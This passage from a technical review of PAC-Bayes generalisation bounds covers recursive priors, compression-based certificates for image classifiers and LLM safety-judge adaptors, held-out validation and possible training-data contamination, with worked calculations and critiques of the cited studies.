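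The same step can be repeated, with each posterior used as the prior for the next stage. In their longest experiment, Wu and colleagues divided 60,000 training images into eight parts, from 469 images in the first to 30,000 in the last. The table gives certificates and test errors on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

| Method | MNIST certificate | MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST certificate | Fashion-MNIST test error |
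|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-free prior | 0.457 | 0.335 | 0.464 | 0.384 |
| Learned prior, half the data | 0.408 | 0.371 | 0.440 | 0.413 |
| Learned prior with a reference classifier | 0.192 | 0.151 | 0.342 | 0.285 |
| Recursive, two stages | 0.321 | 0.139 | 0.404 | 0.266 |
| Recursive, eight stages | 0.158 | 0.097 | 0.242 | 0.192 |

The third method, from Mhammedi and colleagues (2019), bounds how much worse the posterior is than a single reference classifier, then adds a test bound on that classifier. It beat the two-stage recursive method but not the eight-stage one. On MNIST, the recursive method's certificate fell at every stage, from 61 percent after the first to 16 percent after the last. The final value is the sum of 7.4 points from the bracketed term and half of the previous stage's 16.6 percent.

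Wu and colleagues conclude that their method significantly outperforms the state of the art, but they compare it only with their own versions of the earlier methods. Their learned prior gave a certificate of 40.8 percent on MNIST, whereas Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained 2.8 percent with the same split, or about 3.2 percent with the corrected sample size. A likely reason is how the prior was trained. The follow-up study by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that fitting the prior with the quadratic objective gave vacuous bounds unless they shrank the KL term, while ordinary training worked well. The experiments therefore show that reusing data helps within one training method, but not that it lowers the best certificates available.

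Another approach reduces the number of labels needed, rather than the number of examples. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, certify an ordinary network by comparing it with a surrogate, a second classifier that already has a tight bound. Whenever the network is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree. The network's error rate is therefore at most the surrogate's error rate plus the rate of disagreement, and one can bound the rate of disagreement using new, unlabelled examples. If the surrogate has a certificate of 3 percent and the two disagree on at most 1 percent of inputs, the network's error rate is at most 4 percent. The network needs no changes, but its certificate can never be lower than the surrogate's, even if the network is more accurate.

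## Compressed models and language-model safety judges

The PAC-Bayes-kl inequality can bound the risk of a single deployed network if the weights take only finitely many values, because every network can then have a positive prior probability. The prior still has to favour some networks over others, and this preference must be chosen without using the data. It is common to favour networks with short descriptions.

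### Description length as divergence

If a fixed decoding program turns strings of bits into networks, the prior can give a network with an ℓ-bit description a probability of at least 2^(−ℓ), as long as no valid description is the beginning of another. The numbers 2^(−ℓ) then add up to at most one. A compressed file meets this condition once a code for its length precedes it. Lamb and colleagues use a code that adds 11 bits to an 80-bit file and 28 bits to a million-bit file.

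If the posterior puts all its weight on one network, its KL divergence from the prior is at most the number of bits times log 2. For an 80-bit file, the divergence is therefore at most 91 × 0.69, or 63.

For a prior over a list of networks, the log(2√n) term in K is unnecessary. One can apply the Chernoff bound to each network separately, giving each a share of δ proportional to its prior probability, and K becomes the divergence plus log(1/δ), divided by n. Lamb and colleagues drop the term in only one of the square-root bounds they compare, so their certificates are slightly higher than necessary.

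### Safety judges with tiny adaptors

Lamb and colleagues certified guardrail models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. They used two sizes of Llama Guard 3 and three of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They adapted each model to four safety benchmarks, then computed certificates at δ = 0.05 on the same examples used for training.

The base model is part of the fixed decoder, so only the adaptation counts towards the description length. The standard method, LoRA, freezes the model and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. On BeaverTails, the largest benchmark, LoRA adaptors took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. Even the shortest adaptor gives a K of about 1.9 and a kl-inverted bound above 0.9, which is higher than the 0.5 risk of tossing a coin.

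TinyLoRA, a much smaller adaptor, can train as little as one number per layer, which fixed random matrices turn into changes to all the weights in that layer. The larger Llama Guard model has 32 layers, so storing one number per layer, rounded to 2 bits, takes 64 bits. Each layer also needs a 16-bit scale to convert the rounded values back, which adds 512 bits. LoRA-GT, a variant introduced by Lamb and colleagues, shares one scale across all layers, which reduces the total from 576 bits to 80, not counting a few bits for the random seed and other settings.

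The table gives the range of error rates across the five models. The certificates are for LoRA-GT.

| Benchmark | n | Test error, LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.087–0.112 | 0.143–0.204 | 0.360–0.395 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.080–0.116 | 0.134–0.202 | 0.258–0.305 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 0.106–0.118 | 0.139–0.282 | 0.178–0.322 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.140–0.146 | 0.162–0.213 | 0.169–0.226 |

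The certificates are 4 to 10 percent above the test error on BeaverTails and about two to three times the test error on Egida. The short adaptors are also less accurate than standard LoRA, by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points on BeaverTails and by more on some other benchmarks. For the Brier loss, the BeaverTails certificates are between 0.129 and 0.160, compared with a score of 0.25 for a judge that always predicts a probability of one half.

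The best description length depends on the sample size. For an 80-bit adaptor on Egida with a training error of 15 percent, an extra bit of description lowers the certificate if it removes at least 0.7 of the 792 possible training errors. On BeaverTails it must remove about 12 of 300,567, a far smaller share. Rounding to 2 bits raised the training error by 6.5 points on average, and rounding to 4 bits raised it by 0.4. Accordingly, 2 bits gave lower average certificates on the two small benchmarks, and 4 bits gave lower ones on the two large benchmarks.

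Lamb and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the adaptation affects the certificate more than the size of the base model does. This follows largely from the formula, which penalises every bit of the adaptor but not the base model.

Their results tables also leave out the guardrail models without an adaptor. A model fixed in advance needs no description, so on Egida K would be only log(20)/792, or 0.004. An unadapted model with an error rate of up to about 32 percent would have a certificate as low as the best one in the table. Without this comparison, it is hard to tell how much of each certificate is due to the adaptation.

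### Why the quadratic bound came last

Lamb and colleagues computed several bounds for their judges. Their main certificate, a form of Catoni's bound, has the same value as kl inversion. On average, the square-root bounds were about 0.015 higher, and the quadratic bound and the λ-bound, which are equal at the best λ, were about 0.069 higher.

They attribute the larger gap to a penalty that grows with the square root of KL/n. This cannot be the reason, because the square-root bound has such a penalty and did better. It did better because the two bounds cross at 1/4, the square-root bound is smaller above that value, and many of these certificates are above it.

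For an 80-bit adaptor on Egida, K is (63.1 + 6.7)/792 = 0.088. The next table compares the bounds for this adaptor at a training error of 15 percent and for an 80-bit adaptor on BeaverTails at a training error of 16.5 percent.

| Bound | Egida, K = 0.088 | BeaverTails, K = 0.00024 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.423 | 0.174 |
| Square-root | 0.360 | 0.176 |
| Kl inversion | 0.335 | 0.173 |

Of the 20 LoRA-GT certificates on the error rate, 11 are above 1/4, including all ten on the two small benchmarks. The square-root bound must be tighter in those 11 cases. The quadratic bound is tighter for all five models on BeaverTails, so the reported averages depend on the mix of benchmarks and adaptors.

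The choice of formula matters just as much when the fixed classifier is a prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text, and these probabilities can serve as the prior. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, searched for a prompt that would make Gemini 2.0 Flash detect hate speech. The selected prompt, "Is this hate speech?", had a divergence of only 17.4 from a prior that already included a description of the task.

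Madras and colleagues report a bound of 0.468 at 90 percent confidence and a test error of 0.112. They used the Tolstikhin–Seldin formula, which gives 0.468 for about 255 examples but 0.61 for the 160 mentioned in their text. For 255 examples, the quadratic bound would be 0.40 and kl inversion would give about 0.31. The guarantee itself is also questionable, because the search tested more accurate prompts on more examples, whereas the theorem requires n to be fixed in advance.

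### Comparison with held-out validation

In an appendix, Lamb and colleagues compared their certificates with bounds from held-out data. They set aside between 0.1 and 50 percent of the training examples and applied kl inversion to the error on those examples. When the held-out share was small, the PAC-Bayes certificates were lower than the held-out bounds, by up to 0.27 on Egida and 0.24 on OpenAI Moderation. The held-out bounds became lower at a share of around 10 percent on these two benchmarks and 1 percent on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two stayed within 0.03 of each other.

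The crossover occurs at a small number of examples, since 10 percent of the Egida sample is only 79 and 0.1 percent is less than one. PAC-Bayes therefore has a clear advantage only if fewer than about 100 to 300 labelled examples can be spared.

A validation bound can also certify the more accurate LoRA adaptors. With standard LoRA, the largest Qwen3Guard model misclassified 9.7 percent of the 196 examples in the Egida test set. This gives a bound of about 17.5 percent after correcting for the choice of the best of six configurations. The PAC-Bayes certificate for the same adaptor is vacuous, and the one for LoRA-GT is 36 percent. However, the validation bound needs extra labels for a fifth of the dataset.

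Lamb and colleagues also used certificates to choose among nine LoRA-GT configurations of the smaller Llama Guard model. Choosing by certificate gave an average test error of 21.7 percent, compared with 20.9 percent when they chose by validation error on a 10 percent split. On Egida, choosing by certificate favoured the shortest adaptor, so the test error was 20.4 percent, compared with 16.8 percent when they chose by validation error.

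Their main objection to validation bounds is that they depend only on the observed error and the number of examples. Two adaptors with the same validation error get the same bound even if one is a thousand times longer. This is no disadvantage for someone who only needs a guarantee, but it matters if the bound is also meant to show why a model generalises.

### Has the base model seen the examples?

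Here the prior includes the base model, so the guarantee does not hold if a guardrail model was trained on the certification examples. Lamb and colleagues say that the benchmarks are standard evaluation sets for these models and that they know of no overlap with the training data. But they computed the BeaverTails and Aegis certificates on the published training splits, which developers are free to train on.

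Other guardrail models have been trained on these datasets. *ThinkGuard* (2025) describes a model trained mainly on BeaverTails, and *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) lists training examples from both BeaverTails and Aegis. There is less evidence that the models in question were trained on them. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses both datasets for evaluation, but this does not establish whether the model was trained on their training splits. According to *GuardReasoner* (2025), the training data of the first Llama Guard is private, so outsiders cannot check it for overlap.

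A base model that had memorised the BeaverTails training split should make fewer errors there than on the test split. For the largest Qwen3Guard model, the certificate of 16.9 percent implies a training error of about 16 percent, and the test error is 16.2 percent. The model therefore probably did not memorise the training split alone, but a model that had seen both splits could also have similar error rates on both. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that guardrails performed much worse on newly written prompts and suggests contamination as a possible cause, although the new prompts may have been harder.

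Certifying on examples collected after the release of the base model would remove the doubt.

### Does a tight bound explain generalisation?

A valid bound shows that a network's error rate is low, but not necessarily why. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, argue that the reason is compressibility. They trained image classifiers by adjusting a short list of numbers, which a fixed random matrix turned into changes to all the weights. They then rounded and compressed the list. Letting the list's length vary with the difficulty of the task added a few bits to the compressed description. With data-free priors, they certified error rates of at most 11.6 percent on MNIST, with a description of about 0.4 kilobytes, and 58.2 percent on CIFAR-10, with 1.2 kilobytes.

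Their case rests mainly on what happened when they changed the data or the network:

- After they shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, the bound was 100 percent for every list length. Networks that fitted the random labels had descriptions longer than the training data.
- Convolutional networks were more compressible than fully connected ones on ordinary images, but lost this advantage when the pixels were shuffled.
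- Starting from a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, lowered the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2 to 35.1 percent.
- Training on all the data at once, without the randomness of small batches, hardly changed the bound. Lotfi and colleagues infer that this randomness is not needed to explain generalisation.

The result for random labels follows from a counting argument. There are so few short descriptions that at most one in 1,024 random labellings can be shortened by 11 bits or more. A network that fits the labels perfectly is a description of them, so it can almost never be much shorter than the labels.

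Lotfi and colleagues argue that bounds with learned priors do not explain anything, because the bound leaves out the fitting that produces the prior. They make the same point about pretraining, because the bound covers the fine-tuning but not the pretrained network. This also applies to the safety judges, whose certificate covers an adaptation of around 100 bits but not the base model's existing ability to recognise unsafe text.

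In *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, Zhang and Louis (2025) dispute the explanation after testing the compression bounds on training sets of different sizes. The compressed network's training error was large and rose towards its test error as the training set grew. They conclude that this error determines the value of the bound more than the complexity term does. The KL divergence stayed almost flat on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 as the number of examples grew, although a measure of learning difficulty should change with more data.

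The certificates and file sizes that Lotfi and colleagues report give mixed support to the first finding. On CIFAR-10 they imply a training error of about 32 percent, which is more than half of the certificate. On MNIST the implied training error is only about 4 percent, so the complexity penalty makes up most of the 11.6 percent certificate.

The criticism applies best to ImageNet, where the bound describes a far worse classifier than the networks whose success it was supposed to explain. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) predicted a sharp bound if a network with 90 percent training accuracy could be compressed to 30 kilobytes. Lotfi and colleagues compressed a network to 46 kilobytes, but their risk certificate of 94.1 percent implies a training accuracy of only about 26 percent.

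The flat KL divergence is weaker evidence. Zhang and Louis report it for fixed list lengths, such as 3,500 and 10,000 numbers on CIFAR-10. A list of fixed length, rounded to a fixed set of values, takes roughly the same number of bits to encode whatever the sample size. Lotfi and colleagues instead choose the length that gives the lowest bound, so a fair test would repeat that choice for each sample size.

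Earlier in 2025, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* had defended bounds of this kind, arguing that they can be informative even when the number of possible networks is enormous, because they depend on which networks are likely under the prior. This answers the older worry about counting parameters, but not the objection that the compressed network differs too much from the original. Lotfi and colleagues leave open how to relate the two networks. They also acknowledge that their bounds favour smaller networks, although larger ones tend to generalise better. They claim only that compressible networks generalise, not that networks must be compressible to do so.

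Zhang and Louis prefer a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. For a fully connected network on MNIST, this bound was 14.2 percent. It stayed the same when they rearranged the pixels of every image in the same way, which makes no difference to such a network. When they rearranged the training and test images independently, test error rose to about 49 percent and the bound to 53.2 percent. But they estimate the probability with a Gaussian process, which approximates very wide networks, so their bound cannot reflect the choice of training method or the features a real network learns.
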